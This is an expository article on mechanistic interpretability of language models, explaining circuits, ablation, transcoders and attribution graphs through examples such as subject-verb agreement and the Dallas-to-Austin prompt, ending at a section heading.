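# How complex is the computation behind a language model's simple outputs?

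## What would make a model's computation simple or tangled

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Often the continuation is obvious to any reader. After "The parents", for example, the verb should be "are" rather than "is". The model's calculation behind that choice involves hundreds of thousands of internal parts. Researchers disagree about whether it is a tangle of small causes or a few simple mechanisms that only look complicated when examined in detail.

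Anyone with an open model can read all of its parameters, the numbers that training fixes, and all of its activations, the numbers that its parts produce on a given prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this record to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and notes that it is still not an explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Much of the disagreement starts at the first step, because a network can be divided in more than one way.

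### From a prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that much later work relies on. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, that vector has 2,304 entries. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), and both add their output to the sum. With r for the stream, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, layer i computes

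rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Whatever an earlier layer added stays in the sum. A later layer can cancel it only by adding its negative.

Attention blocks move information between positions, using several heads in parallel. A head gives every token so far a weight, multiplies each token's vector by a matrix V, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies the result by a second matrix O. It then adds this output, hᵢ = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, to the stream. The weights A determine which positions the information comes from, and V and O determine what information is moved. In "The keys to the cabinet", the verb depends on a noun three tokens back, so attention has to move the information that "keys" is plural to the last position. In "The parents", the subject is the last token, so that information is already there.

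The MLP block processes each position separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a neuron that is unusually easy to interpret in Gemma 2B, an earlier model. Neuron 2069 in MLP 13 promotes plural verb forms and suppresses singular ones when its activation is positive, and does the reverse when its activation is negative.

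After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary (about 256,000 in Gemma 2). Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and researchers usually measure this difference in experiments on grammar.

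### A small graph or an enormous one

Every part adds to the same running sum, so any part can directly influence any later part, even one many layers later. It is therefore natural to draw the model as a computational graph, with parts as nodes and their influences on each other as edges. This description does not define what counts as a part.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) drew the graph in two ways for five models. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes, made up of eight heads and one MLP block in each of its 26 layers. With single MLP neurons as nodes, it has 239,616, about a thousand times as many. The model's technical report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), gives a feedforward width of 18,432, but this counts both halves of a gated design in which two numbers are multiplied to make one activation, so each layer has 9,216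 neurons.

The number of possible edges grows even faster than the number of nodes. The coarse graph allows roughly 26,500 direct connections between nodes, while the neuron graph allows about 27.6 billion for a single token position. Many researchers count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes, which raises the total further. Both graphs describe the same arithmetic, so whether someone calls the model's computation large or small usually depends on which graph they chose.

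### Features, circuits and ablation

Engineers built the model's heads and neurons, but the variables it computes with may be something else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about variables the model uses. "The subject is plural" would be a feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning particular combinations of the neurons in a layer. A direction sometimes lines up with a single neuron, but often it does not. The word "feature" has no settled definition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three without committing to any.

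A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe the standard example, a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A graph of such units can't be interpreted one edge at a time. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that connection stands for 25 possible relationships.

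One hypothesis for why this happens, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint traces of others, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once. The 2022 paper demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained on artificial data, where five features could share two dimensions. The view that large language models do the same is widely held, but it is an extrapolation.

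A sparse autoencoder, which builds on that hypothesis, is a second, smaller network trained after the language model. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values f = g(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and g is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. The list can be eight or more times as long as x. The autoencoder then reconstructs x from the few nonzero values, always with some error, so the features don't account for all of the model's activity. Related networks supply the nodes of attribution graphs, which trace the causes of a single output.

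Units can also be too small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces. The pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a single head in that model typically does only part of a computation.

Whatever its nodes are, a circuit is a small part of the computational graph that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. The evidence for a circuit comes mostly from ablation, in which researchers switch parts off and see what changes. The simplest way is to set an activation to zero, but the activation may never be zero in normal use, so many studies substitute its average over a set of prompts or its value on a contrasting prompt. The choice of replacement has a limited effect, at least for heads and MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani repeated their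 experiments with averages in place of zeros, the losses in accuracy correlated at 0.97 for these parts and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

### Four questions inside one

"Is the computation complex?" combines four questions: how many parts contribute at all, how many are enough to reproduce the output, whether one explanation covers many prompts, and how long a description a person needs. The answers don't all indicate the same level of complexity, even for a task as short as predicting "are" after "The parents".

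Strictly speaking, nearly every neuron contributes to the output, since any nonzero activation adds something to the residual stream and slightly changes the logits. It is more useful to ask how fast the contributions shrink from the largest to the smallest. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) ranked the neurons in the final MLP layer of several models by how much each one improved the prediction. For rare tokens, about one percent of the neurons stood clearly above the others. For common tokens there was no such group, and the contributions declined smoothly, following a power law. "Are" is a very common token. If the pattern holds for it, there is no natural gap at which to stop counting, so any figure for the number of neurons "involved" depends on the chosen threshold.

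Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a benchmark that includes this prompt, paired with "The parent" and "is". They ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, less than 0.05%, gave a nearly perfect result across four kinds of sentence.

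The two hundred neurons were only part of the computation, because the attention heads kept running and the ablated neurons still contributed their average activations. The test also measured only the preference for one verb form over the other, so the same neurons may be enough to choose "are" over "is" but too few to choose "are" over "were" or "who".

The number of neurons a model uses for the same task can also change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B, a smaller open model. The model had learned the skill by step 2,000 of 143,000. The number of neurons at the subject noun needed to account for half of the effect was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Accuracy was 99.0 percent at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end of training.

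Whether one account covers many prompts is a separate matter, since a small circuit could be a different small circuit every time. Yao and colleagues built theirs by hand, from sentences like "The keys to the cabinet". It has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the position where the verb comes next. To test it they gave the circuit the activations it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, or the reverse, and left the wording alone. The model's preference moved 83 percent as far as it does when the noun itself changes. (This is a different test from running the circuit with everything else ablated, so the 18 neurons and Arora's 200 are not rival answers to the same question.)

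The figure was 80 to 89 percent on sentences with relative clauses and 82 percent on examples from Wikipedia. On plain sentences of the "The parents" type it was 78 percent, and ablating the circuit removed 67 percent of the preference, the weakest result of the set. The researchers attribute this to the different structure of these sentences. That is plausible, because the circuit was found by tracking how grammatical number moves between positions, and in these sentences it has no distance to move. The account extends well beyond the sentences it came from, but it failed when the researchers appended an adverb.

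A model can also use different evidence to choose between the same two verbs. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that recur together. One group of nine neurons helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after the word "there", as in "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there". No subject comes before the verb in that clause, so an explanation of how the model chooses the verb after "The parents" might not apply.

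Whether a computation looks simple also depends on how it is described. A complete description always exists, because every multiplication can be listed in order. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation and notes that it formally proves that the network gives this output for this input. Such a list is useless to a reader, though. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes neuron-by-neuron accounts as perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, and borrows the principle of minimum description length from statistics, which holds that the shortest adequate description is the best. Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B has a short description. Some neurons respond to plural subjects, an attention head carries that signal to the position where the verb is due, and later neurons make the matching verb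 form more likely. The signal in the head fits into one of its 256 dimensions.

Those three clauses leave out several details. Some of the late neurons make the correct verb less likely, and a second head carries part of the signal. The first MLP block, which the researchers suspect first constructs the plural signal, is outside the circuit because ablating it breaks everything. Including these details requires a longer account, and how long it needs to be depends on what the reader wants to predict.

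A short explanation can also be hard for a person to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a measurable target for explanations, but acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, so a short formula would count as simple even if it took a person a week to unpack.

The number of parts in a circuit is a poor guide to how long its description must be. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost nothing, while removing several disrupts the prediction. One sentence can describe what all six do, but a circuit of a few polysemantic neurons might need a page for each. Arora and colleagues found circuits that are small by earlier standards, but still say that a reasonably comprehensive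 one has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Researchers have three possible explanations when a model's computation looks complicated. Training and architecture may have left behind redundant or accidental machinery that the task never needed. The task may require the many parts, including some for cases that a short prompt doesn't bring out. Or the computation may be fairly simple and only look complicated because researchers have divided it into units that don't match it.

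## Tracing the causes of a single output with attribution graphs

Ablation can show that a few hundred neurons are enough for a task, but not how one part of the computation leads to the next. Attribution graphs are meant to show those steps, for one prompt and one predicted word at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method that later projects have copied and extended. They developed it at Anthropic and tried it on 18L, an 18-layer research model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

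Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew many attribution graphs for Haiku and concluded in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that faithfully describing the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in fairly simple contexts. Whether this size reflects the model or the method depends on how researchers make the graphs, since some steps add nodes and others remove them.

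### Replacing the MLP blocks

MLP blocks are the first obstacle, because a concept's effect usually passes through many nonlinear neurons in each block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder is an added network that receives the same input as an MLP block and is trained to produce the same output, using a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at once. Those units are the features, and researchers can trace effects through them instead of through the neurons.

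Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. With xᵢ for the stream at layer i and zᵢ for the list of feature activations there, the transcoder computes

zᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢ xᵢ)

where Eᵢ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Its estimate of the MLP output at layer i adds up what the features of all layers so far have written there:

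m̂ᵢ = D(1→i) z₁ + D(2→i) z₂ + … + D(i→i) zᵢ

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring each estimate close to the true output, with a penalty for active features.

The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and it missed about 11.5% of the signal by the researchers' normalised error measure. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Someone reading a graph therefore has only a few hundred active features per token to interpret, but they are drawn from a set of millions.

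Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model that can run by itself. For 18L, its most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out tokens that the original model got wrong and obvious ones that it predicted with more than 80% confidence. The score is still low for a model meant to explain another one, partly because small errors in early layers disturb later ones.

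### Making the graph exact for one prompt

To match the original model more closely, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also fix the attention patterns (each head's weights on the tokens so far) and the denominators used to normalise the residual stream at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

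*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the same method, notes that such a model behaves identically to the original, but only on the given input. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes supply whatever the features lack, and even a useless transcoder would produce it.

What the researchers gain is linearity. With attention and normalisation held fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, and the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is the weight of the edge between them:

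edge(s → t) = aₛ × Σₗ d(s, l)ᵀ J(l) e(t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the source, d(s, l) is the vector it writes at layer l, and e(t) is the direction in the residual stream that the target responds to. J(l) is the fixed linear map that carries a vector from the source's position at layer l to the place where the target reads, straight along the stream or through attention heads. The sum covers every layer from the source's to the last one before the target. If the source's activation is 3 and the rest of the expression equals 0.2, the source adds 0.6 to the target's input.

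The finished graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing causes backward stops at them.

### Measuring influence along every path

A feature can affect the output through other features as well as directly. To count both kinds of effect, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. They put the results in a table A with one row per target and one column per source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

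B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A small graph shows how this works. Suppose that feature f1 takes all of its input from a token's embedding, while f2 takes half from the embedding and half from f1. The logit takes 0.6 of its input from f2, 0.3 from f1 and 0.1 from an error node. Three paths lead from the embedding to the logit:

| Path | Strength | Steps |
|---|---|---|
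| embedding → f1 → logit | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 2 |
| embedding → f2 → logit | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 2 |
| embedding → f1 → f2 → logit | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 3 |

The embedding's influence on the logit is therefore 0.9. The average path length, which the researchers use to measure a graph's complexity, is about 2.3 steps. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that makes the output less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely.

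Two scores measure how much of a graph the features account for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of end-to-end paths from embeddings to logits that run entirely through features. In the small graph, it is 0.9. The graph completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, averaged across nodes with more weight for more influential ones. In the same graph, it is about 0.95 if the logit has a weight of 1.

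The replacement score is the stricter of the two because an error early in a chain also counts against everything after it. If f1 took half of its input from an error node, the replacement score would drop to 0.6, but the graph completeness score only to 0.82.

Real graphs show the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, whose features write only to their own layer's output. In a representative pair of graphs for one prompt, completeness was almost equal (0.80 cross-layer, 0.78 per-layer), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. For another prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

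Path length probably accounts for most of the difference in replacement score. If every step keeps 80% of the influence within the features, a chain of 2.3 steps keeps about 60% of it. At 78% per step, a chain of 3.7 steps keeps about 40%. (The scores and the path lengths come from different prompts, so the closeness of the match is partly luck.)

In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint review of the method. In their tests on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, cross-layer transcoders also generally did better than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference wasn't dramatic.

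They also found that imitating the model's outputs more closely doesn't guarantee a better graph. When they trained one set of transcoders further to match GPT-2's predictions, the divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

### From millions of edges to a few boxes

Before simplification, the graphs are far too large to read. With 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt in Haiku would have about 2,350 active features, which can form up to 2.8 million pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report that graphs for short prompts can have millions of edges.

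Researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes that most influence the output and then the most influential edges between them. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports similar sizes, with 600 to 5,000 features per graph before selection and 200 to 700 after.

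How many nodes remain depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. For one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues published four versions:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest version has about a ninth of the nodes of the largest and two thirds of its completeness. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while the first version has 99 more nodes than the second and scores only 0.04 higher. The researchers say they chose their default by hand to balance keeping the important paths with keeping the result readable.

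Fifty-five nodes are still a lot for the acronym of a four-word name, so the researchers finally simplify the graph by grouping nodes by hand into "supernodes". In their example, 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases or contexts. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

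After grouping, the graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for producing that word's first letter in the right place. Those features promote both the "DAG" logit and features for producing "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there.

That account takes only a few sentences, but it depends on grouping features by hand. The researchers concede that this grouping is subjective and probably loses information, though none of the automatic methods they tried could replace it. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour the hand-drawn diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that these make up a large fraction of the features active on a given prompt. In an arithmetic problem,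 for example, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, and many others only make it more likely that the output is a number.

A graph's size also depends partly on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary captures more of the model but tends to split one role among more nodes, so the number of nodes partly depends on how many features the researchers chose to train.

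### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph shows how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model could instead have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a direct one. In their graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Positive edges also run directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas. One late feature makes "Austin" less likely, and they suspect it helps regulate the model's confidence. Almost every prompt they examined had more than one route to the answer.

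This account describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model by changing the activity of groups of features. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital mostly unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

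Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in another model, Gemma 2 2B, using *circuit-tracer*, their open-source version of the method. With a reworded prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, "Austin" fell to 9% and "Sacramento" rose to 30%.

These experiments are good evidence that a representation of the state helps produce the answer. They are weaker evidence about how much it contributes compared with the direct route, because the interventions are so strong. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting features to zero wasn't enough to change a prediction, and they frequently had to set the features to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

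Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. In these tests the researchers fix the attention patterns and, up to a chosen layer, the MLP outputs. A direct effect of one feature on another is then almost certain to appear, because the same linear calculation produces both the effect and the edge's weight. The informative results are the indirect effects, such as the change in the final word after an intervention on the Dallas features.

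The Dallas prompt is also not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. They present the published cases as successes, and say that even in these they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A short explanation of the Dallas prompt could therefore leave out much of the computation.

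### Why most prompts resist the method

One reason attribution graphs fail is that they don't explain why attention heads move information from one position to another. The graphs include the information moved, but they treat the attention patterns as fixed. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word and no other.

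Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025 to answer such questions. Before the model converts them into weights, a head's attention scores are products of two vectors, one from the position that is looking (the query) and one from the position it might look at (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

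score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a query feature, aⱼ and vⱼ are those of a key feature, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. The researchers list the pairs by size. They also work out how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

In the Sally example, the important heads respond to features for an aunt's or uncle's name at both positions, and more generally to any name. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get this effect. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the loss.

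Kamath and colleagues also used the extension to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. When the researchers replaced a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads, the answer changed to "No". The same heads appear to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with yellow, as one might expect. In this case the mechanism may be a direct check, which is simpler than working out the answer and then comparing.

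But including attention makes the graphs larger. With a hundred active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 feature pairs for a single head. The number of possible chains of heads between two layers also grows exponentially with the distance between them, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer and allowed edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path now has to pass through every layer, which makes it much longer by the earlier measure even though the model is the same. The edges that pass through MLP blocks are also no longer linear, so they may apply only to the prompt being studied.

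Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes one alternative, in which a team at Fudan University gave attention its own sparse, interpretable nodes in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changed the model, retraining GPT-2 to attend to fewer positions. After retraining, about a sixteenth as many query–key pairs were needed to account for 90 percent of the attributed effect.

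A second gap is that the graphs contain only active features, but an output sometimes depends on a feature that something else has switched off. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin to find this, because a graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have left out the suppressed features. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and no one yet has a general way to pick out those that matter.

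Attribution graphs also can't trace causes through the error that the transcoder leaves, which they show as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. The same limit appears with a more ordinary prompt, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Kamath and colleagues showed that heads find the right option through features that mark a correct answer, and that moving those features to another option changes the model's choice. But error nodes largely hid how the model works out which answer is correct.

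Finally, the local replacement model can match the original on a prompt and still respond differently to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues found that, across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also made the same small change in both models and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, and the effects differed much more in size than in direction.

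So the graphs predict a feature's immediate effects fairly reliably, but are much less reliable for effects many layers later. This is a weakness in a method meant to explain chains of steps. The successful interventions show that broad groups of features can have the predicted effect on the output, but they don't test the thousands of finer predictions in each graph.

### When the shorter graph is less faithful

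Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths than per-layer transcoders largely because they merge repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaces these with features at layer 1 that write to all later layers.

In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a signal that stays the same size becomes relatively weaker, and the model has to keep amplifying whatever it will need later. Seven Copenhagen features in a row may be there to amplify the same signal, which is a good reason to merge them. Merging them also shortens the graph and removes the risk that a single missing feature will break the chain.

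In the per-layer graph, however, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The shorter, cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues say, the cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that it reaches the right answer by different steps than the model does.

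*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a model whose steps are known. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features had become a lookup table from inputs to answers, whereas a per-layer transcoder kept the second step.

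Training rewards this shortcut because, once a feature is active, having it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty for writing to N layers grows roughly with the square root of N, while activating a new feature in each of those layers would incur about N times the penalty of activating one. The researchers looked for the same bias in Gemma 2 2B and found that nearly all the contributions to the output in its cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in per-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

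Per-layer and cross-layer graphs can lead to opposite conclusions about what a model is doing. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs work together with features for words related to selling, and memorisation makes only a small correction. In the cross-layer graph, the prediction looks like pure memorisation, with direct links from the words of the licence to the answer.

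The researchers then found that the verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* nonetheless leaves open the possibility that the cross-layer graph is right about this prompt and that the per-layer transcoder shows intermediate structure the model doesn't have.

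Per-layer transcoders can learn features that don't reflect how the network computes its output. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained an ordinary transcoder to imitate a network that computes absolute values, and repeated one input many times in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that input alone, although the network processed it like any other. This happened because the training penalised active features, and memorising the repeated input let the transcoder use fewer of them. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly, but presented this as a preliminary result in a toy problem.

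The perturbation tests on 18L don't clearly favour cross-layer or per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders better predicted the size of effects one layer after a perturbation, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders. The two kinds predicted the direction of effects about equally well. So although the bias towards early layers is real, it hasn't made cross-layer graphs less faithful on every measure.

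People also disagree about how much a skipped step matters. When the study was discussed on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader said they cared about unfaithfulness only where it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits could produce the same output for every input and still work differently, and that these transcoders are meant to show how the original model solved the task.

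The researchers propose a test that could distinguish later layers that only reinforce a feature's signal from those that add a step by turning it into something new. The test blocks what one layer passes to the next for that feature and leaves everything else running. The behaviour should survive in the first case and break in the second. For Copenhagen, that would mean cutting the links between the Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model and checking whether it still answers "Denmark".

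## How small a circuit can reproduce a behaviour

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. Researchers can also study a behaviour that many prompts share by testing how much of the model they can switch off before the behaviour disappears. If a tiny part of the model is enough, the computation may be simple, depending on what the switched-off parts still contribute and how narrowly the researchers define the behaviour.

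Later circuit studies followed the example of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18 percent, for a task that a child finds easy. They sorted these heads into seven groups. In outline, the mechanism is clear. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the name that remains.

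In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from smaller units, the features of sparse autoencoders. They found that fairly small groups of features could account for much of a model's behaviour. Later researchers have used the subject-verb agreement tasks they assembled to compare features with neurons.

### Measuring what a circuit keeps

The experiment has the same steps whatever the units are. Researchers score every unit by its estimated influence on the behaviour, keep the k highest-scoring units, ablate the rest, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They repeat this for other values of k. For agreement, the measurement m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

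Write m(M) for the result with the whole model running, m(∅) for the result with every part ablated, m(C) for the circuit alone, and m(M∖C) for everything except the circuit. The two standard scores are

circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose that the four measurements for "The parents" came out like this (the numbers are invented):

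| Parts left running | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" |
|---|---|
| All | 4.0 |
| None | 0.5 |
| Circuit only | 3.65 |
| All except the circuit | 0.85 |

Faithfulness is then 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9, meaning the circuit alone keeps 90% of the preference for "are", and completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1, meaning 10% remains when the circuit is removed.

Completeness can reveal that a circuit leaves out a mechanism when faithfulness does not. If a model had two separate mechanisms, each able to produce the full preference, a circuit containing only one of them would have a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness would also be 1, because the other mechanism would still produce the full preference with the circuit removed.

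As k increases, faithfulness should rise towards 1 and completeness should fall towards 0. The size of a circuit is usually the smallest k at which both scores are close to these values. Both scores are ratios of averages over many prompts, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and falls short on the other half can still get almost perfect scores.

### Ranking hundreds of thousands of parts

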